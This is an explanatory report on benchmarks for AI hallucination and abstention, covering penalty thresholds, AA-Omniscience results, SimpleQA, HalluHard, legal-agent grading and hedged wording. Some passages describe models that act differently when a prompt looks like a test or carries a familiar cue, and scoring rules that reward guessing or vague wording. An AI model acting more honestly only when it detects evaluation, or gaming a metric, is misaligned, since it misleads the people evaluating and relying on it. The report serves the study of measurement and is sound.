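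A model might ignore a threshold because it cannot judge its own chance of being right, or because it does not apply the threshold to that judgement. To separate these explanations, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Supplying the probability therefore did not fix the problem, although some models also took their own opinion of the answer into account. Two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better, at 0.46 and 0.31. But on real questions with the added line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

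In tests, larger models have adjusted more to the stated threshold, but still not by the right amount. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested models on 1,000 four-option questions with thresholds from 0% to 100%. According to Moon's summary, the large models abstained more as the threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so abstaining was never the best choice at that threshold.

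Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model in the same study, had the opposite problem. It abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that made the model abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Their main results for Gemma therefore reflect a favourable prompt, and a benchmark with fixed wording might not produce the same behaviour.

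Very large penalties do not seem to solve this. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), 11 frontier models answered mathematics, medical and science questions under stated penalties of up to 100 points, with an instruction to maximise the expected reward. A penalty of 100 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 99%. Moon describes such prompts as only partly effective, and cites a study by Cheng-Kuang Wu and colleagues in which frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew but still departed from the best policy. Those models chose better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

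That suggests using code, rather than relying on the model, to withhold uncertain answers. Moon asked each model separately whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the response into a probability, and had code withhold any answer whose probability was below the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell as the threshold rose, as it should. At a threshold of 50%, 46% of questions were answered, and 71% of those answers were right. At 75%, 17% were answered and 82% of those were right, and at 90%, 4% were answered and 89% of those were right. But the conversion did not always work on new questions. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with a threshold of 75%, the result was worse than abstaining on every question.

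Other experiments confirm that a test's instructions can change how honest a model appears. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a model play a text-adventure game and end by declaring its quest complete or unreachable. It made one of these two claims in 38 of 40 games. When Bronder added "incomplete" as a third option on the same maps, the model made one of the original claims in only 7 of 40 games and chose "incomplete" in 28. "Incomplete" could never count as wrong, so the model may have chosen it because it was safe. In a separate comparison, adding one sentence that explained how to win cut false declarations from 18 in 59 games to none in 58, partly because fewer games reached a declaration. Bronder tested only one system, and the added sentence explained the game's goal without mentioning a penalty.

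The measured abstention rate also depends on how abstentions are counted. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted many replies as abstentions even though they contained no explicit statement of abstaining. For one reasoning model, the grader counted 20% of replies as abstentions, while a program that looked for phrases such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%. Moon recommends that anyone who uses open rubrics publish the rule for classifying replies along with the abstention rate, the model's response to the threshold and some measure of which questions it answered.

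### When nobody states a threshold

Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real use, because someone who asks a chatbot what PGGB stands for does not say how they will score the reply. They also say that a closed test with penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, although setting those penalties is difficult. An open rubric removes that judgement from the task. It also scores replies only as correct answers, errors or abstentions, while a helpful person might express uncertainty by saying "I would guess...".

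Businesses that deploy models could supply some of the missing thresholds. For example, the operator of a medical assistant could state one in the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, provided that the model follows such instructions reliably. When no threshold is stated, users depend on the model's default behaviour, which open-rubric scores don't measure. A model could follow every stated threshold and still present guesses as fact when a question comes without one.

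Training on open rubrics could teach a model to be cautious only when the prompt contains the familiar note. Moon produced a small example of this by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to follow the Nature wording at thresholds of 50% and 90%. At 75%, a threshold not used in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. When Moon put "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question, it answered more than 90%. A version trained on four thresholds responded to new ones more sensibly, but the same short line still made it answer almost every question. The same training worked better on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the failure is not inevitable, and nobody has shown that frontier models would fail this way.

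Some evidence suggests that models also behave differently when a prompt resembles a test. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) compared test-like and everyday versions of the same tasks on GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model. The test-like prompts produced much longer reasoning with little consistent gain in accuracy. Prompts that praised caution reduced confident errors and increased hedging, while prompts that praised competence produced shorter and riskier answers. The study tested only one 2025 model, but its results show that caution can depend on cues that most users will never provide.

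Test designers can look for the problem by rewording the note, using thresholds that developers have not seen, and asking the same questions without a note. The version without a note is closest to how people ordinarily use models. To score it, however, the designer has to decide how heavily to penalize wrong answers, a decision that is more contentious without an open rubric.

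## Short-answer benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, deducts one point for a wrong answer and awards one for a correct answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be correct. The company launched the benchmark in November 2025 and has since run it on most major models. A year of results can help show whether models fabricate less because they recall more facts or because they abstain more often.

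### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original set of 6,000 questions, which covers 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions. It took facts from authoritative sources, preferring recent ones, and turned each into a question with one short answer, such as a name, a date or a number. It then revised or removed questions that were ambiguous or depended on one source's text. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law into one about a Privy Council case decided in 2020, and it dropped a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified.

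The team also tried each question on models from several developers and used the results to keep the test hard. The scores therefore describe behaviour near the limits of a model's knowledge, and a model that often fabricates on this test may fabricate much less in everyday use. Jackson and colleagues warn that the questions' wording may favour GPT-5 models, because GPT-5 wrote it.

Each model answers without web search or other tools. The prompt asks for only the answer and adds, about admitting ignorance, that "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This falls between a closed and an open rubric, because the prompt implies that errors are penalised but does not give the 50% threshold.

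A second language model, the grader, compares each reply with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that only admits uncertainty counts as not attempted. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, then

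> accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
>
> net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
>
> hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right. Partial answers count as zero in the net score but lower the hallucination rate.

Only three of the 36 models in the original paper scored above zero, so a program that always abstained would have come fourth. The model that abstained the most still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version could cut the penalty to 0.5, which would lower the confidence threshold to 33%. A model that answered every question and got half right would then score 25 instead of 0.

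### The October 2026 revision

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the changes in version 1.1, which the company released in October 2026. The new set has 3,000 questions. The company removed the 600 questions it had published in 2025 and questions that had become too easy to separate the models, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or had errors. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions are different, so a drop between versions doesn't mean that a model has become worse.

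Publishing a benchmark's questions lets other researchers check it, but developers may also train on them, deliberately or by accident. A model trained that way should do better on the public questions than on the private ones. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* compares net scores on the two sets for 86 models. The scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. However, the comparison was made at launch, when developers had had little chance to train on the newly published questions, so it mainly shows that the public questions are a fair sample of the whole set. Repeating it in a year would better test whether developers have trained on them. That test would need to look at each developer separately, since an average over 86 models could hide a large gain by one of them.

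### Results in early December 2026

In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score (67) and accuracy (79%), while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

Fable 5.2 has the best net score, but it gave a wrong answer to about 57% of the questions it did not get right. The leaderboard's summary does not give this hallucination rate, so it is inferred here from the model's accuracy (79%) and net score (67). The difference between them means that the model answered about 12% of all questions wrongly, out of the 21% it did not get right. Because both published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

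Gemini 4 Carbon made far fewer errors. Its hallucination rate of 4% means that it answered at most about 4 of every 100 questions wrongly, whatever its accuracy. It also gave fewer correct answers, because it had less knowledge or abstained more often. Carbon was not in the top three on net score, and third place scored 64, so its accuracy cannot have been above about 66%. Which model is better depends on how heavily errors are penalised. If Carbon got 60% right, it would have got 1.6% wrong and would overtake Fable 5.2 at any penalty above about 1.8.

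Fable 5.2 has the top three net scores (67, 65 and 64), each at a different level of reasoning effort. If the 3,000 questions are treated as a sample from a larger pool, a score of 67 has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so small gaps near the top are weak evidence of a real difference. The Claude scores may also include answers from a second model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Claude Fable 5 in June, a fallback mechanism sent Claude Opus 4.8 the messages that were flagged as a safety risk. This happened in about 8% of tasks across the company's tests, mostly on scientific questions.

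### How the metrics can mislead

Three imaginary models show how much the choice of metric matters. Each takes the same 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50 | 20 | 55 |
| Wrong | 20 | 20 | 45 |
| Abstained | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 20% | 55% |
| Net score | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 40% | 25% | 100% |

A has the higher accuracy and B has the lower hallucination rate, though both make 20 errors. B's rate is lower because it answers fewer questions correctly, so its errors are divided by the 80 questions it did not get right, while A's are divided by 50. If B correctly answered 30 of the questions it now declines and nothing else changed, its results would match A's and its hallucination rate would rise from 25% to 40%.

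The hallucination rate in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, and is the share of those that it answers wrongly instead of declining to answer. A model that answers all 100 questions and gets 99 right therefore has a hallucination rate of 100%, so the rate is not the chance that a given answer is false. The March 2026 leaderboard lists Gemini 3 Pro with an accuracy of 56% and a hallucination rate of 91%, which could not both be shares of all its answers because they add up to more than 100%.

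The metric also favours small models that rarely answer. In December 2026 the third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belonged to LFM3-1.7B, which has under 2 billion parameters. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for mid-September, the lowest rate was 1%, for the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B. Such a model may be useful in a system that passes unanswered questions to a search engine or a larger model, but a low rate doesn't measure how many questions it can answer. Not all small models are cautious. In March 2026, Gemma 3 4B answered 8% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 99%.

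The net score avoids these problems because each error lowers it by the same amount, however much the model knows, but accuracy still needs to be reported alongside it.

### SimpleQA, Humanity's Last Exam and other tests

SimpleQA penalises errors differently. OpenAI had people write its questions, each with a single answer that should not change over time. A second person answered every question independently, and OpenAI kept only the questions on which their answers matched. Writers also had to find questions that at least one of several replies from OpenAI models got wrong. The test therefore selects for difficulty, as AA-Omniscience does, though its questions are closer to general trivia.

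Besides accuracy, SimpleQA reports the share of attempted questions that a model gets right. Its F-score is the harmonic mean of the two. With N questions, c correct answers and i wrong ones, it works out as

> F = 2c / (N + c + i)

One more guess with probability p of being right adds 2p to the top of this fraction on average and 1 to the bottom, so guessing raises the score when p is above F/2. The confidence threshold therefore rises with the model's score. A model with an F-score of 0.3 gains from any guess that is more than 15% likely to be right, while one with 0.9 gains only if the guess is more than 45% likely to be right. The F-score is enough to rank the small GPT-5 model above o4-mini in OpenAI's comparison, by about 0.30 to 0.24. But it discourages guessing least in the lowest-scoring models, and its threshold can never exceed 50%.

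SimpleQA Verified, which Google researchers released in 2025, keeps the F-score but cuts the test to 1,000 questions. The researchers removed duplicates, corrected or dropped unreliable reference answers and balanced the topics. These changes reduce measurement error but don't change the incentive to guess.

Jackson and colleagues chose a fixed penalty over the F-score to punish wrong answers more strongly. They credit the SimpleQA paper with suggesting an average score that subtracts a penalty for each wrong answer. That paper left the size of the penalty open, and Jackson and colleagues set it at 1.

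Humanity's Last Exam does not reward abstention. Models are prompted to give an explanation, an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. A separate calibration error takes the root mean square of the gaps between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers, which gives large gaps more weight than a plain average would.

The calibration error tends to fall as models answer more questions correctly, even if they report confidence no more carefully. A model that reports 90% confidence on every question has a calibration error of 70 points if it gets 20% right, but only 20 points if it gets 70% right. The grading instructions also penalise plain abstentions. Under them, the grader records a confidence of 100% when a reply gives none, and a reply without a final answer cannot be correct. A reply of only "I don't know" is therefore recorded as wrong with 100% confidence. The model would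 have to state a low confidence as well for its caution to count in the calibration figure.

In 2026 the exam's makers released HLE-Diamond, a cleaned set of 1,000 questions split evenly between reasoning and knowledge. Artificial Analysis again asks models to report their confidence in the same way, but it publishes only the share of correct answers, overall and for each half.

Google's FACTS Benchmark Suite averages accuracy over four tests, so a wrong answer and an abstention affect its headline score equally. HalluLens, an academic suite from 2025, includes questions about invented animals, medicines and other things, for which declining is the only right response. On its ordinary short questions, it counts errors as a share of attempted answers. By that measure, models A, B and C above would have error rates of 29%, 50% and 45%, which reverses the order of A and B. Error rates from two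 suites are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator.

### When the grader is wrong

When a grader marks a right answer wrong, accuracy falls by one question but the net score falls by two, because the model loses the point it earned and also receives a penalty. If the grader did this to 2% of right answers, the net score of a model with 79% right and 12% wrong would fall from 67 to about 64, and its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%. The hallucination rate of a cautious model with 60% right and 1.6% wrong would rise from 4% to nearly 7%. Grading mistakes make up a larger share of a model's recorded errors when the model makes fewer real ones.

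Faulty reference answers have the same effect. SimpleQA's designers estimated that about 3% of its questions had such problems. On such a test, a model that answered every question correctly would get a net score of 94 and a hallucination rate of 100%, because all of its recorded failures would be answers marked wrong.

Some grading decisions are also matters of convention. Under the original AA-Omniscience instructions, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. An answer of "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is version 1.5.0 of a program. A reply that admits ignorance and then suggests two possible names counts as not attempted, even if one of the names is right. This rule avoids penalising honest hedging, but it also leaves false suggestions unpenalised when they follow a disclaimer.

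Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the first grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did. Artificial Analysis later switched to Gemini 3 Flash and then, in August 2026, to GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores across the updated tests rose slightly because grading had become more robust, and that most models' composite index scores changed by less than a point.

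The effect on hallucination rates seems to have been larger. In June, Claude Fable 5 had a net score of 40 and, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, a hallucination rate of 55%. Those figures imply that it answered about 61% of questions correctly and 21% incorrectly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave the same model an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, which implies that it answered 22% incorrectly. The share of incorrect answers had barely changed, but the hallucination rate was almost nine points higher because it is calculated only over the questions the model did not get right, and there were fewer of those.

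Claude Opus 5 followed the same pattern. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported a hallucination rate of 50% at release. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for mid-August, its accuracy of 61% and net score of 37 imply a rate of about 62%. The most likely explanation is that the new grader accepted answers that the old one had marked as partial or not attempted, but Artificial Analysis has not published a breakdown that would confirm this. Variation between repeat runs or changes to the models' settings could also have contributed, although the paper's own repeat runs varied very little.

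### Knowledge and abstention, November 2025 to December 2026

The next table lists models at or near the top of the net-score ranking. The percentages of wrong answers and the last hallucination rate are inferred from the published figures.

| Model and date of the figures | Correct | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 5 | 48% |
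| Gemini 3 Pro, March 2026 | 56% | 40% | 16 | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, March 2026 | 55% | 22% | 33 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | 65% | 22% | 43 | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 43 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 (v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 67 | about 57% |

At launch, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first because it guessed less than Grok 4 and GPT-5, the most accurate models at 39% each. Gemini 3 Pro took the lead within days by answering more questions correctly, not by guessing less. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4. It also gave more wrong answers than Claude 4.1 Opus.

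Gemini 3.1 Pro shows the clearest gain from abstaining. Compared with Gemini 3 Pro, its accuracy was less than one point lower, but it gave about 18 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions and its net score was twice as high. Google may have taught the newer model some facts that offset correct answers lost to caution, so abstaining alone could have lowered accuracy by more than one point. Still, the result shows that a leading model can avoid nearly half its errors with almost no loss of accuracy.

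Not all other developers followed. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard for late April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%, but a net score of only 20. Per hundred questions, it got about 2 more right than Gemini 3.1 Pro and about 15 more wrong.

When Claude Fable 5 took first place in June, Artificial Analysis attributed its lead mainly to higher accuracy. Its successor, Fable 5.1, attempted more of the questions (93.4%). This added about 2 correct and 2 wrong answers per hundred questions, so the net score did not change, although plain accuracy scoring would have shown a gain of about 2 points.

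Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Fable 5.1 and showed more restraint. If it had kept Fable 5.1's hallucination rate of 73%, its higher accuracy alone would have cut wrong answers from 24% to about 15%. Greater restraint would then account for the remaining fall to 12%. This split is rough because the two models answered different sets of questions. The new questions are unlikely to explain the overall improvement, though, since they lowered most models' scores.

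Over the period, the best net score rose from 5 to 67 and the leader's wrong answers fell from 31% to 12%, mostly because the leading model answered more questions correctly. The leader's hallucination rate was 48% at the start and about 57% at the end, which shows no sign of a large fall even allowing for the change of grader. The models with the lowest hallucination rates did not lead on net score. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at launch, at 26%, but answered only 16% of questions correctly. By April 2026 a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 had reached 17%, and by December Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 4%.

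## Scoring long answers, conversations and agents' work

AA-Omniscience can give each reply a single grade because every question has one short answer. People also ask models for biographies, legal memos and help over many messages. A single grade can't describe a biography that makes 40 claims, of which 35 are true, three are false and two are hedged with "probably".

False claims also differ in importance, since inventing a criminal conviction does far more harm than getting a birth year wrong by one. Some bad answers contain no false statement of fact. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal software, points out that a response can name the right legal doctrine and misapply it, or reach a defensible conclusion while omitting a material issue. Abstaining also works differently in long answers. A good one gives the information the model has and states what is missing, so the model has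 to answer or abstain on each claim separately.

### Splitting an answer into claims

Most evaluations of long answers follow the same steps. A language model splits the answer into claims that can each be true or false on their own. For example, "She was born in Warsaw and won a Nobel Prize in 1903" becomes "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1903". An automated search then looks for evidence on each claim, a model judges whether the evidence supports it, and a formula combines the verdicts.

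The search step can cause scoring errors. As Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) explain in *HALLUHARD*, most evaluations use a program called SAFE, which runs five Google searches per claim but shows the judge only the snippets from the results page. Snippets are enough for facts that encyclopedias cover, but a true claim can look unsupported if the evidence is in a table or footnote, and an ambiguous snippet can make a false claim look true.

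Splitting an answer into claims also affects the error count. If a biography names the wrong university, and therefore the wrong city and supervisor, the judge may record three errors for one mistake.

### How the formula can reverse a ranking

Suppose a grader has a list of 20 facts that a good biography of a chemist should contain. A short answer gives five of them, all correctly. A long answer attempts all 20 and gets 17 right and three wrong.

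| Scoring rule | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its claims that are right | 100% | 85% |
| Share of the 20 facts given correctly | 25% | 85% |
| Right minus wrong (L = 1) | 5 | 14 |
| Right minus 3 × wrong (L = 3) | 5 | 8 |
| Right minus 9 × wrong (L = 9) | 5 | −10 |
| 1 point if nothing is wrong, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

The short answer ranks higher under three of these rules and the long one under the other three. With an error penalty, the ranking changes at L = 4. Of the long answer's 15 extra claims, 12 (80%) are right, which matches the confidence threshold for a penalty of 4. The threshold for short questions therefore also applies to each claim in a long answer.

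If an answer is scored by the share of its claims that are right, adding a claim less reliable than the rest lowers the score on average, so a model can protect a high score by saying very little. Counting the right claims and subtracting a penalty for each wrong one avoids this, but then a model can gain points by adding true trivia, unless the grader counts only facts on a list.

Weights can change the result again. If one of the long answer's errors were a false criminal conviction and the grader counted it as 20 ordinary errors, the long answer would score −5 at L = 1 and rank below the short one. The grader can't tell from the claims alone whether 20 is the right weight.

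### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test long answers within conversations. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines and 200 on coding. A second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two replies, so each conversation has three turns. The researchers instruct the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

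To check those citations, the judge runs up to five rounds of searches per claim, opens web pages and PDFs in full, and keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then checks whether the cited source exists and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. The second check catches false claims about real sources. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but said that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although its designers required answers that would not change over time.

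HalluHard's rate differs from the share of claims that are false because a true statement counts as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't support it. The judge also extracts only claims that come with a reference, so it can miss false claims without one.

Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole response for invented packages, imports or function calls, and counts it as a hallucination if it contains even one. The overall average therefore mixes shares of claims with shares of coding responses.

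For each model, the team judged up to 1,500 claims in each of the three subjects with citations, and 600 coding responses. The table gives hallucination rates, first without web search, then with it, for the two models they tested both ways. Newer models have since replaced both.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% → 35.6% | 44.8% → 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% → 52.6% | 84.0% → 29.6% |
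| Medical | 74.0% → 48.8% | 85.6% → 29.2% |
| Coding | 32.2% → 15.8% | 25.7% → 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% → 38.2% | 60.0% → 30.2% |

On HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average rate of the configurations tested, at about 30%. Rates on older tests of long answers are far lower. Without search, GPT-5 averaged 72% on HalluHard, while the GPT-5 models had rates as low as about 1% on LongFact, which uses well-documented topics. HalluHard's harder topics explain some of the difference, as does its demand for citations, which a model without search has to produce from memory.

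The judge makes mistakes too. Two postgraduate students spent about 10 hours checking roughly 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed on whether a source supported a claim in 92.5% of cases. The HalluHard judge matched their consensus in 87.9%, and SAFE in 81.8%. If the judge were wrong on 12% of both supported and unsupported claims, a measured rate of 30% would correspond to a true rate of about 24%. The check covered only research questions, so the judge's accuracy on law and medicine could differ.

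Models make errors in conversations that single questions cannot reveal. In the subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their earlier mistakes, which remain in the conversation. In coding, the rate fell over the conversation, probably because requests narrowed from building a program to fixing one function. HalluHard averages over all three turns, so a false claim in a model's first reply still counts as an error even if the model retracts it in the third.

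More reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.2's rate on legal questions fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 28.8% at low effort, rose to 33.5% at medium and fell to 25.7% at high. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at all three levels tested, while the number of different references it cited rose from 734 to 1,073. The percentage can therefore stay the same while the numbers of useful and unsupported claims both increase.

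Fan and colleagues also asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things. Models were more likely to abstain on invented artworks and papers than on real but little-known ones. The researchers suggest that a real but obscure work leaves some trace in the training data, which gives the model enough to guess from. Models also abstained much more on these short questions than in long answers. A good abstention rate on a short-answer benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how a model behaves when someone asks it for a memo.

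### Why web search does not always help

Search almost solves short factual questions. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% accuracy on SimpleQA, close to the highest score possible given the benchmark's few faulty questions. On HalluHard, search considerably lowered the average hallucination rates of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2's rate rose by two points on legal questions and Claude Opus 4.5's by three points on coding. Neither rise is much larger than chance could produce in samples of this size, so they are weak evidence that search did harm, but they suggest that it gave little or no help in those two cases.

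On the research questions, GPT-5.2 with search cited a wrong or non-existent source for 6.4% of claims, down from 28.1% without it. But the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of the model's claims, down from 73.8%. Finding a paper's title is easier than learning its detailed results. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so they described details they had not read.

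Claude Opus 4.5 did much better: 29.5% of its claims lacked support, down from 83.9%. Fan and colleagues think this is probably because Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often retrieved research papers. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read and summarise. Such sources suit general questions but are less useful to someone who needs the original research.

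Even with a search tool, a model can make up a detail when the evidence is missing. It can also leave the detail out or say that it could not open the paper, and developers can train search agents to abstain in such cases.

### Legal work with no partial credit

Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, created the Legal Agent Benchmark to test agents on whole pieces of legal work. An agent reads a set of files, drafts the documents the task requires and is graded on a list of yes-or-no criteria. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and a panel of three judges grades each criterion.

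The main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the work meets every criterion. This is a strict standard, since an agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would pass the task only 36% of the time. When Artificial Analysis launched the first version, Claude Fable 5 led with 14.2%.

Version 1.1 adds a check of every document against the task's source files. Work that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination now gets no credit. Harvey had found in studies with legal professionals that hallucinations strongly affected which work lawyers preferred. Without this check, an ordinary checklist of what a memo should contain can miss an invented contract clause that no criterion mentions.

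The rule gives an agent a strong reason to leave out doubtful optional details, because such a detail adds nothing to the score if it is right and can reduce the score for the whole task to 0 if it is wrong. When the criteria require a detail, such as a date, the agent still has an incentive to guess, because admitting that the date is missing scores 0, just as a wrong guess does. Once a piece of work has failed one criterion, further fabrications don't lower its score. For admitting that a date is missing to score better than inventing one, either the criteria would have to accept a clear statement that the files do not contain it, or an invented date would have to score below zero.

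Vals AI, another testing company, runs its own version of Harvey's benchmark and also publishes how often models meet individual criteria. A memo that meets 19 of 20 criteria gets most of the credit by that measure but none in the all-pass rate. The two companies' results cannot be compared with each other, nor can Artificial Analysis' scores from versions 1.0 and 1.1.

### Scoring hedged wording

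Long answers often contain statements such as "the meeting was probably in 1931". If the year is wrong, one grader might record an error and another might treat the hedge as an abstention. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title. Only 35% defined a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. The team also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 said researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

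Kim and colleagues put "I don't know" and "I am not sure but maybe..." in the same category of expressed uncertainty, separate from hallucinations. This keeps honest hedging from being counted as hallucination, but it doesn't distinguish a model that declines to guess from one that adds "maybe" to everything.

A finer method converts the wording into a probability and applies a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score. However, readers interpret the same words differently. Suppose half of them take "likely" to mean 60% and half take it to mean 90%, an average of 75%. If the statement is false, a report of exactly 75% incurs a Brier penalty of 0.5625, while the average penalty over the two groups of readers is (0.36 + 0.81)/2 = 0.585. The extra 0.0225 is the variance of the readers' interpretations. It is the same if the statement is true, so under the Brier score vague wording always adds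 to the average penalty.

Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, keep the whole spread of interpretations of a hedging phrase instead of one number. They collected phrases from three language models, had another model use each one in a set of unverifiable statements, and asked a group of models how confident each statement sounded. Because the statements were unverifiable, the raters couldn't rely on what they knew about the subject. For each phrase, the researchers fitted a curve to the ratings, with an average and a concentration, which is high when the ratings agree.

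Yeh and colleagues then measure how far the truth about a statement should shift readers' beliefs, and multiply that shift by the concentration, which is higher when readers agree on how to take the wording. A false statement therefore scores worst when its wording conveys high confidence and readers agree on how to take it. For a false statement that readers put at 80% on average, the penalty is about 1.9 at a concentration of 20 and 0.9 at a concentration of 1. A developer who optimised this measure alone could improve the score by making the wording more ambiguous, so it needs to be used with another measure, such as calibration error, which Yeh and colleagues also report.

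Their program can also rewrite an answer. It estimates how confident the answer sounds, corrects that figure using past results, looks up phrases that convey the corrected confidence, and has a model insert them. Across five open models and three question sets, this improved calibration by up to 58%.

The raters behind the phrase list are all language models, so using it to score answers meant for people assumes that people interpret "likely" and "I believe" as those models do. Agreement among the models would not establish this, since they may all differ from people in the same way.

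### Asking the same question again

A chatbot that answers a question correctly once may get it wrong on another day or when the wording changes. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff graded the answers by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility.

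Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that many answers were reliable and that no model repeated the core misinformation behind some of the more sensitive questions. However, chatbots sometimes gave outdated figures as current, and several presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied across the UK. Full Fact needed its own benchmark answers to find these errors, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked.

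Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released on November 24, 2026, tests models repeatedly on easy questions, such as school arithmetic and simple logic. A model earns credit for a question only if it answers correctly on every attempt. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. When one correct attempt was enough, the top twelve models all scored between 99.3% and 100%. Most of the failures were therefore on questions the models could answer, but not reliably.

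The strict score depends on the number of attempts. A model with an independent 99% chance of being right on each attempt would pass 90% of questions with ten attempts but only 37% with a hundred. The score also treats one "I don't know" like one wrong answer, since either fails the question. That matters little for school arithmetic, but the same rule on obscure facts would bring back the incentive to guess.

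Kim and colleagues sort errors by cause by asking the same question repeatedly. They reword it without adding hints, and vary the instructions and the randomness of the model's output. If any version produces the right answer, they conclude that the model has the knowledge but applies it inconsistently. If every version produces a confident error, the model probably lacks the knowledge or can't retrieve it. When they re-evaluated 14 published methods on two models, those meant to reduce hallucination worked far better on the inconsistent errors. The labels become fairly stable at about ten rewordings, so the method needs only a moderate amount of computation.

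However, one right answer in many attempts can also be luck. On a question with four plausible answers, ten random guesses would include the right one 94% of the time. Among the questions that Kim and colleagues classed as inconsistent, a median of only 17% of rewordings produced a right answer from a Gemma model, and 13% from a Llama model. Their labels can also be lenient. If a model confidently gives a wrong answer to the original question, never gets it right and says "I don't know" to just one rewording, they count it as having expressed uncertainty, even though the person who asked the original question saw only the confident error.

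## Whether accuracy scoring is what makes models guess

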